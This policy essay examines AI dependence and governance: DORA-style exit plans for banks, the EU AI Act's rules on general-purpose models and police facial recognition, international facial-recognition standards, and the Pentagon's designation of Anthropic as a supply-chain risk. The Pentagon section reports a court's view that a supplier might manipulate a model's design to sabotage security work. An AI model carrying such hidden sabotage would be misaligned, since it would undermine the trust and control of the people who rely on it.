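Finance had several advantages. Supervisors already had legal power over the buyers, so they did not need a new authority to start asking about suppliers. Banks cannot easily ignore questions from the body that licenses them. Officials also remembered 2008, when losses in one country's mortgage market damaged banks across the world, so every large economy can see why it should care about other countries' precautions. In the August letter, Bailey wrote that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

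Agreement was also easier because the FSB asked little of its members. They accepted common indicators and voluntary practices, but none promised to keep a supplier's services available to the others. Both supplier states belong to the FSB, which is encouraging, but their membership does not show whether either would accept a limit on its power to cut off access.

Energy is probably the closest match to finance. It has regulators, licensed companies and failures that cross borders. In September 2003, a fault on a power line in Switzerland led to a blackout across almost all of Italy. Grid operators already share technical rules for that reason, and they could add questions about AI suppliers. The main difficulty may be secrecy, since a list of the models that help to run a grid would also be useful to an attacker.

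Hospitals are regulated buyers too, and in many countries the state pays for most of them. A health ministry could copy DORA's register and exit plans on its own. But disruption in Polish hospitals does little harm to patients in Portugal, so governments have less reason to press one another to take precautions. They would gain mainly from sharing the cost of tests and bargaining with suppliers together. These are good reasons to cooperate, but less urgent than the fear of a banking crisis spreading from another country.

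Public services are the hardest case because a tax office or benefits agency has no licence that a supervisor could withdraw, and the government that would supervise its suppliers is also their customer. A complete register of public contracts would reveal which models the police and intelligence services use, and many states would refuse to share that. States could leave those bodies out of the register and still cover tax, benefits and schools. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires energy companies, many health providers and central government bodies to manage the security of their supply chains, but it creates no counterpart to DORA's lead overseer.

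### Dependence that supervisors manage but do not reduce

None of these rules requires a bank to use fewer services from a dominant supplier. A bank can comply with DORA while running every critical tool on one company's model, as long as it has assessed the risk and written an exit plan. The European authorities can inspect a dominant supplier but cannot break it up or cap its market share.

Exit plans can even give false comfort. Suppose that 20 banks use developer A and each names developer B as its fallback. Each bank has tested its plan and could move in a day if it moved alone. But if A fails, all 20 will try to move at once, and B may have spare capacity for only three.

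Designation might also help the largest suppliers, because customers may take it as a sign of quality. The British regulators anticipated this and forbade designated companies from suggesting that the status is an endorsement. They can do less about the cost of compliance, which very large suppliers can bear more easily.

The figures in the UK survey date from before either regime applied, so these rules can't fairly be blamed for the concentration it found. The rules are also useful without changing any supplier's market share, because a bank that can switch in a day is less dependent than one that needs a year, even if it never switches. Plans for switching therefore reduce dependence if they have been tested, but otherwise they mostly document it.

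Supervisors who want to go further could adapt an existing banking rule. International standards generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital. A similar rule could limit the share of a bank's critical services that depend on one foundation model. Alternatively, it could require banks to use a different model for a small part of the work every day, which would show that the alternative works and give its supplier some steady income.

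Either rule would have drawbacks. The second model might be worse than the first, and the FSB warns that too many suppliers can leave a firm with systems too complicated to manage well. These drawbacks are easier to justify for payments than for drafting emails. Because every bank could split its work between the same two developers, supervisors would also need to set some limits for the whole sector, which they can't do until they know which models the banks are using.

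## The EU AI Act: rules for powerful models and for police use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the most powerful foundation models and police use of facial recognition. This makes it a good test of the claim that states can agree more easily on rules for such models than on rules for police use of facial recognition. The Act only partly supports that claim. EU governments fought over both subjects in 2023, and the model rules they eventually accepted mostly concern systemic risk from the models' capabilities and barely address dependence on them.

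### Which models count as a systemic risk

The Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Every developer that offers one in the EU has some basic duties, and developers of GPAI models "with systemic risk" have more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

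The word "specific" is the main obstacle to counting dependence as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it and conclude, with some regret, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Help with building a biological weapon could meet that test, but an outage probably could not, because a hospital that loses its discharge-letter tool is in the same trouble whether the underlying model was the best in the world or five years old.

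This definition is hard to apply, so the Act adds a threshold for training compute. Under *Article 51*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. Training one with 70 billion weights on the same data takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, although the model might still be good enough to draft letters for every hospital in Europe.

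A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless this argument persuades the Commission.

Hacker and colleagues also object that the definition's standard keeps changing. As better models appear, an older one stops being among the most advanced, even if its customers and risks stay the same. The presumption slows this down, since the total computation used to train a model never falls, but the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Institutions have had the most time to build their routines around older models, so a category that gradually drops those models is poorly suited to limiting dependence.

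### Reach among business users

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output. Mishcon de Reya gives the other three: test results, the number of registered end-users, and reach. The Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

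The criterion of 10,000 business users is the closest the Act comes to measuring dependence, but it is a loose measure. Suppose ten software firms build letter-drafting tools on one model and sell them to 4,000 hospitals. If only the firms have accounts with the developer, the model has ten business users. An image generator with 10,000 design studios among its customers meets the criterion, even if every studio could quickly switch to a rival.

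*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), recognises part of this problem. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and warns that counting API customers can greatly understate that number, because one customer may run a product with many users. It proposes that the firms running such products also report their monthly users, so the doctors at the 4,000 hospitals would be counted.

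But Röttger and colleagues worry about a different danger, that a widely used model with political or cultural biases could slowly shift what a whole society believes. They expressly leave out the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance, and they say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. The last claim is reasonable for bias, but less obviously true of a model that fails in every hospital at once.

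The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria without a new law, so it could in principle add a criterion for how long customers would need to replace a model. But this may not achieve much. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) presents reach as an alternative to capability, but Hacker and colleagues read the definition itself as requiring advanced capabilities. Designation would also impose duties that lawmakers designed for a different problem.

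### What developers have to do

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make the models misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the models and the machines they run on against attack and theft.

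The four duties help the hospital if the danger is a stolen or misused model. None of them requires a developer to give notice before retiring a model, keep an old version running or help a customer move to another. Even the incident-reporting duty may not apply to a loss of service. The Act's general definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that ended after 18 days might not qualify unless it harmed a patient.

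All GPAI developers must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do, unless the models are open-source and pose no systemic risk. This duty is more useful to a dependent customer. The firm behind the letter-drafting tool could use the documentation when choosing a second model, though it would still have to test that model on real letters.

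Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Until a European standard replaces the Code, developers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

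The safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to Hacker and colleagues, the drafters disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, and the list is a compromise that favours the extreme dangers. Signatories must also consider wider risks to public health, safety and society. A conscientious developer could consider, as part of this, what would happen to hospitals if it withdrew a model overnight, but none of the four listed risks would lead it to do so.

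Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. This is a better result than a voluntary code usually gets, but the list lacks important makers of open-weight models, which a hospital might want as a fallback.

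### Live facial recognition by police

The Act's best-known police rule concerns real-time remote biometric identification. A typical system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer within seconds. Article 5 forbids police to use such systems in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

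Suppose police believe a kidnapper is about to take a child through a railway station. They can switch on live recognition only if their country has passed a law that allows this use. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. The use must be limited to a set time, area and group of people they are looking for. In an emergency they can start without permission but must ask the judge or authority for it within 24 hours. If either refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection authority of each use. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of a match.

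These are serious safeguards, but the ban is narrower than it sounds. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that it covers only the use of these systems, so European companies can still make and sell them. Identification usually stops being "real-time" once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. If the police in the example searched the station's recordings the next day, the ban would not apply. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and regulates them separately. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) discusses this distinction and asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

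Each government also decides whether its police may use the exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that rights groups say the exceptions weaken protection. It also reports a warning that practice could differ between member states. The public will see little of that practice, because police register their systems in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

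The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private contractor running live recognition for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, but a police force using the same cameras to find burglars is not. Governments accepted judicial supervision of their police but rejected any EU rules for their intelligence services.

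### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no special rules for foundation models, but it did ban police from using live biometric recognition, with exceptions. Of the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Council, which represents the member governments, took its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament took its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models. It also wanted a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*, while the governments wanted to keep exceptions for their police.

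The dispute over powerful models came later than the one over police use and was less expected. By October 2023 negotiators had broadly settled on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it, and Parliament's representatives left one meeting early because there was nothing more to discuss. The three governments then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would publish information about their models and face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

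The French and German governments feared that the rules would hold back Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, was a prominent critic of the rules.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the Act. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law if there are at least four of them, and these three have about 47%.

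The final talks ran from 6 to 8 December. Negotiators settled the main terms for foundation models in a first session of about 22 hours. They returned on the Friday to resolve the remaining disputes, mainly over police biometrics, and reached a deal late that night. Parliament gave up its complete ban in return for the safeguards and several other prohibitions, such as one on emotion recognition at work. The three governments accepted binding duties for the most powerful models, but the threshold exempted most smaller developers, and a code of practice became the main way to comply. President Macron criticised the model rules within days, and France withheld its approval until early February 2024.

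### Whether models were the easier subject

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly brought down the AI Act to avoid binding rules on foundation models. All three are democracies with similar laws, and none had a frontier developer, so the episode is a problem for the claim that states will readily agree about these models. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the buyers gained from a rule and only the supplier lost. France and Germany were buyers, but they hoped to become suppliers and opposed binding rules as a supplier would.

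Still, the dispute over models was easier to settle because money was at stake. Negotiators could adjust a threshold or replace a detailed rule with a code of practice until the cost to Mistral was bearable. On policing, they found no compromise that would bind every country, so they limited what governments could allow police to do and let each government decide how much to permit within those limits.

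The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. It also widens the AI Office's authority over products built on those models, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes an exception for systems used in law enforcement and border management. Governments accepted a central supervisor for models but not for police use of AI, which is probably the best evidence in the Act that policing is the harder subject.

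France and its allies opposed duties on developers, not limits on dependence, and many rules on dependence bind the customer instead. A year earlier, the same governments had adopted DORA, which requires banks to keep exit plans and contract registers, with much less public argument. France wanted to protect Mistral partly to avoid depending on American companies. A government with that motive might welcome a rule that makes hospitals test a second model, since Mistral could supply it. It would probably resist a rule that makes every developer keep old models running for years, which small companies can least afford.

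Either kind of agreement is easier to reach in the EU than in most places, because its members share a court and a charter of rights and can outvote one another. A worldwide agreement would lack these advantages, so the Act is weak evidence that the wider world could agree on police safeguards. It does count against the idea that a package of both must fail, at least where no single government has a veto.

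### The law in December 2026

The duties for GPAI developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine is about €1.1 billion, six times the maximum total of DORA's daily penalties. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

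The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The EU, like the US government, can therefore now take away a model that hospitals use. The Act does not require that those hospitals have a replacement first.

The rules for models kept to their timetable, but other parts of the Act have been delayed. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems days before they were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and certain police work, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules on searching recorded footage are among those delayed, including a requirement for police to get authorisation for many such searches.

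The ban on live recognition has applied since February 2025, but enforcement has been weak. The European Commission reported in 2026 that the rules for enforcing the Act's prohibitions would not start until 2 August 2026, and that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as their starting date, probably because the Act's provisions on penalties took effect then. It found that, about a year after the bans began to apply, nobody had announced any enforcement action.

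Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay to the high-risk rules. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until that October. In the amending law of July 2026, legislators cited delayed standards as a reason compliance had become more burdensome than they expected. Providers of GPAI models can use the Code of Practice until standards for those models are ready.

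The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates seem wiser, because companies send many of the experts who write standards and have less reason to finish a standard if the law waits for it. A government that wants a standard on dependence should probably set a date for the basic duty, such as keeping a tested fallback, and let the standard supply the details when it is ready.

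### Whether the rules spread abroad

The EU's data protection law changed how companies handled data far beyond Europe, an influence that scholars call the Brussels effect. If the AI Act works the same way, other countries could get safer models without negotiating anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on this.

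Christoph, writing in 2026, doubts that it will. To comply with the data protection law, companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, after which they had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, a developer can sell one model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers get full risk assessments, and others get whatever their own law requires. Building the model is the main expense, and keeping two sets of documents adds little to it. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might eventually require changes to the model itself.

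Iradukunda (2025) starts from that exception. The safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so developers that sign the Code will in effect follow it worldwide.

Each argument fits some duties better than others.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
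| Documents for customers | Yes, cheaply | Small |
| Incident reports to the AI Office | Yes | Small |
| Safety training that changes the weights | Only by keeping two models | Large |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Hardly, if one set serves every market | Large |
| Filters on requests and answers | Often, through customers' accounts | Uncertain |

Iradukunda is therefore probably right about the most important safety measures, at least for companies that signed. Christoph's argument holds for most of what a foreign regulator or hospital would want to read. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024, during a dispute over data protection, Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for new Llama models that could process images. Schwab and colleagues also cite Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU once spread its technology rules while few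 people were paying attention, and that those conditions no longer exist.

Protection against dependence would spread beyond the EU less easily than safety would. Suppose the EU required developers to give a year's notice before retiring a model. A developer could put that promise in its European contracts and still give a hospital in Nairobi only 30 days. Since it would have to keep the model running for Europeans, it could keep serving Nairobi at little extra cost, but it might prefer to move everyone else to a newer, more profitable model. A country outside the EU would therefore need its own rule on notice, or a common standard that its hospitals could write into their contracts.

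## Facial recognition: shared tests, disputed uses

Facial recognition shows fairly precisely where agreement on AI standards stops. American and Chinese companies enter the same public tests, but their governments have never agreed on whom the police may watch with the technology. Dependence is harder to separate from policing with foundation models, because police and armed forces have begun to depend on them too.

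### Tests that rivals share

The United States and China both participate in the joint ISO and IEC committee on biometrics. Its main standards for testing accuracy, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, define the errors a system can make and specify how a laboratory should count and report them. A part published in 2024 covers differences between demographic groups.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known public tests of facial recognition. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In 2020, one of these tests included 221 algorithms from 150 organisations, and seven of the top ten were Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Entrants in March 2026 included developers from Vietnam and India, as Biometric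 Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports.

Companies take part because good results help them sell software. The American vendor ROC (2025) advertised that it ranked first among Western vendors in one test and third in the world. Two non-Western rivals ranked higher. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) states that the agency does not endorse the products it names, and the US government has sanctioned some of the companies that make them. In 2019 it put eight Chinese technology firms on an export blacklist for their role in abuses against Muslim minorities, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Several of these firms were entering NIST's tests at the time.

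### False matches and missed matches

Facial recognition software converts each photograph into a set of numbers, compares two sets and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software counts the pair as a match. It can make a false match, by pairing photographs of two different people, or a missed match, which NIST calls a false non-match, by failing to pair two photographs of the same person.

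Suppose a tester compares 10,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person, and 10 million pairs that each show two different people. The software misses 50 of the same-person pairs and wrongly matches 10 of the different-person pairs. Its missed-match rate is 0.5% and its false-match rate is one in a million. Raising the threshold for declaring a match would produce fewer false matches but more missed ones, so a fair comparison between products holds one rate fixed. ROC, for example, reports its missed matches at a false-match rate of one in a million.

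Even at these rates, searching a crowd can produce many false alerts because the software makes so many comparisons. If a station used the same software to check 100,000 passers-by a day against a list of 1,000 wanted people, it would make 100 million comparisons and produce about 100 false alerts. If five people on the list walked through, the software would probably recognise all five, so about 100 of the day's 105 alerts would be wrong. With a list of only ten people, there would be about one false alert a day. Results in a real station would be worse, because people do not pose for the cameras. NIST tests searches separately because they involve so many comparisons, and in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) the error rates depend on the number of people in the database as well as on the threshold.

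NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes another NIST report from 2019, which measured demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. If a group's rate is ten times higher, an innocent member of that group is ten times as likely to set off a false alert in the station. A government that buys its cameras abroad can learn a lot from such a report, whatever it thinks of the United States.

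But the test results would be the same whether the list contained 1,000 kidnappers or 1,000 journalists. Better software would wrongly flag fewer passers-by, but it would also find more of the journalists. NIST can measure how well a system recognises people without asking why the police want to find them, which is probably why rival states accept its tests. A shared test of whether two models make the same mistakes in discharge letters would have the same advantage.

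### Chinese proposals at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN telecommunications agency, whose members are governments. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. American and European companies focused more on other standards bodies, such as the IEEE, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Chinese companies had more opportunity to shape standards at the ITU, whose standards are influential in developing countries.

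The proposals had a partly commercial purpose. They would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, so a city that bought cameras from one Chinese company could add software from another. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that China has long tried to get international standards to match the way its products already work.

The facial recognition draft went further by requiring systems to store detected features, including race and skin colour, in a database. Its sponsors expected fast-track approval. Human rights lawyers objected that this was a policy recommendation, not a technical specification. That seems right, because a police force that bought a compliant system would get a field for race whether or not anybody in the country had debated it. *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) reports that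 Mehwish Ansari of the free-speech group Article 19 also complained that there were "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" at ITU standards meetings.

The ITU has a fast approval procedure for technical texts and a traditional one for texts with policy or regulatory implications. Under the traditional procedure, the ITU formally consults governments, and a single government's opposition at the final meeting can normally stop a text. The draft that became ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* moved to the traditional procedure in March 2020, and members agreed to stop work on it in April 2021, as its objectors had wanted.

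ITU members have approved other surveillance standards. ITU's *Results from previous meeting(s)* lists three from March 2019, on big data, cloud computing and system architecture for visual surveillance. In December 2022 members approved ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), with support from Huawei, China Telecom, China Mobile and Dahua. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025) reached the last stage before approval in October 2025. Police can follow a driver across a city by recognising the car, so it is hard to find a principle that would allow this standard and forbid the one on faces. Publicity probably explains some of the difference in how the two were treated. Much of the newer work is harmless, such as the camera inspection of solar farms, electricity substations and underground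 cables included in ITU's *Executive summary* (2026).

Stopping the draft did not change police practice in China. In November 2020 China adopted a domestic facial recognition standard that sorts skin into white, black, yellow, brown and other, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. The objectors did keep an international label off such systems, which may have mattered to buyers in other countries.

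### China's rules and American practice

China has since adopted quite detailed rules on facial recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the ministry that runs the police jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025.

The rules are strict for private companies. If a chain of gyms wants to let members in by scanning their faces, it must first explain the purpose, the method and the possible effects. If it relies on consent, it must get that consent separately and let members withdraw it easily. Members who refuse must have another convenient way in. The chain may not put the equipment in its changing rooms. It must assess the effects on privacy in advance, and it normally has to keep the face data on the scanner and not send it over the internet. Once it has stored the faces of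 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file details with the provincial authorities.

The rules for watching the public are much looser. Facial recognition cameras in public spaces must be necessary for public security, cover a reasonable area and have clear signs. Unlike the EU's rules on live recognition, the measures do not require a judge's permission or limit searches to serious crimes. Other Chinese laws can override several of the duties, and research and the training of algorithms are exempt. The government encourages companies to check faces against the national population database instead of collecting their own face data. This leaves fewer copies for criminals to steal but gives the state a larger role in everyday identification.

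The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition. Illinois requires businesses such as gyms to get written consent, while many other states do not, and the rules for police vary between states and cities. Federal regulators have mostly acted after the harm was done. They banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years because bad matches had led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes that case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest,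 but a careful review of the footage by an officer would have prevented it too.

On paper, a gym member in Shanghai has clearer rights against the gym than a member in most American cities. The same is not true of rights against the police. Americans know about the nine arrests partly because victims could sue and journalists could publish, both of which are much harder in China. The two governments could probably agree, if they wanted to, that private companies should post signs, get consent and offer alternatives, but either one seems unlikely to accept the other's advice on its police.

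### What UNESCO's 193 members accepted

States did agree about surveillance in one text, though. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, including China, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It states that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

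There is little sign that the Recommendation changed what police do. Iran was also a member, and in April 2023 its police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women who were not wearing headscarves. China's 2025 measures restrict gyms far more than police. The EU banned social scoring, but the European Commission had proposed that ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation, but these assessments mainly cover laws and institutions, not how many people the police are watching.

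The Recommendation is not binding and does not define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and describe its own cameras as targeted. States found it easy to agree on the wording because it committed them to almost nothing. The Recommendation may still have influenced some national laws in ways that are hard to trace.

### A treaty that leaves out national security

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, sought a binding agreement and opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". The convention covers public authorities, including police, but parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests (Council of Europe, 2024). Those activities must still comply with international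 law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the convention's obligations were so broad and "fraught with caveats" that they raised doubts about enforcement. The national security exemption is large because the government that wants to use it also decides, at least at first, what its security requires. An ordinary burglary investigation should fall under the convention, but a government could claim the exemption for watching a protest.

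Even so, few states have committed. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

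The convention is more useful against private companies than its flexible wording suggests, because the EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to them. But states did not accept a binding limit on surveillance for national security in either of these international texts.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Police can buy facial recognition without using a foundation model. Foundation models help them later, when they have more recordings, messages and records than anyone can review. A model can translate and summarise thousands of intercepted messages overnight, and pick out people whose purchases and journeys fit a description. An agency that relies on a model for this is also subject to the supplier's terms of use.

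The Bot Mutiny blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, as an appeals court later described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

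The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The two sides are further apart than this suggests. For instance, US agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives. This might be both lawful and what most people would call mass surveillance.

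The department's better argument was that it could not depend on a company that might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) puts it. Anthropic replied that it had no way to control its models once the department was running them in classified settings. That would reassure a commander about the version already installed, but not about the next one, which Anthropic would still train. But openly refusing a contract term is very different from sabotage, and one of the appeal judges said in May that there was no evidence of malice. The Pentagon could also have bought from a competitor. Declaring Anthropic a risk also prevented the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

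Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations made under different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

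On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because rulings in favour of the executive had not survived there in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

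### Whether a rule on dependence can avoid surveillance

The Pentagon and the hospital with the letter-drafting tool both worried that a supplier would withdraw a model they relied on. This complicates the argument that states can agree on dependence and leave policing aside. Suppose an international standard required a supplier to give every customer a year's notice before withdrawing a model. If an agency began to use the model for mass surveillance, the supplier would have to keep serving the agency for another year. Negotiators could add an exception for customers who break the terms of use, but they would have to decide which terms count, because otherwise a supplier could forbid almost anything and cut off any customer it chose.

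A requirement to keep a tested backup could similarly weaken a supplier's limits on police use. Axios reports that other model makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. A police force that can switch to one of them in a day has little reason to care about the first supplier's limits. The backup rule would make existing police powers easier to use, though it would not add any new legal power.

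Civil liberties groups might reasonably object to this, though they should not expect much from suppliers' terms. The disputed surveillance clause protected only Americans, not people in Berlin or Nairobi. A company can also change its terms at any time, or lose the customer to a less scrupulous competitor. A law limiting what the police may do is better protection, if a country is willing to pass one.

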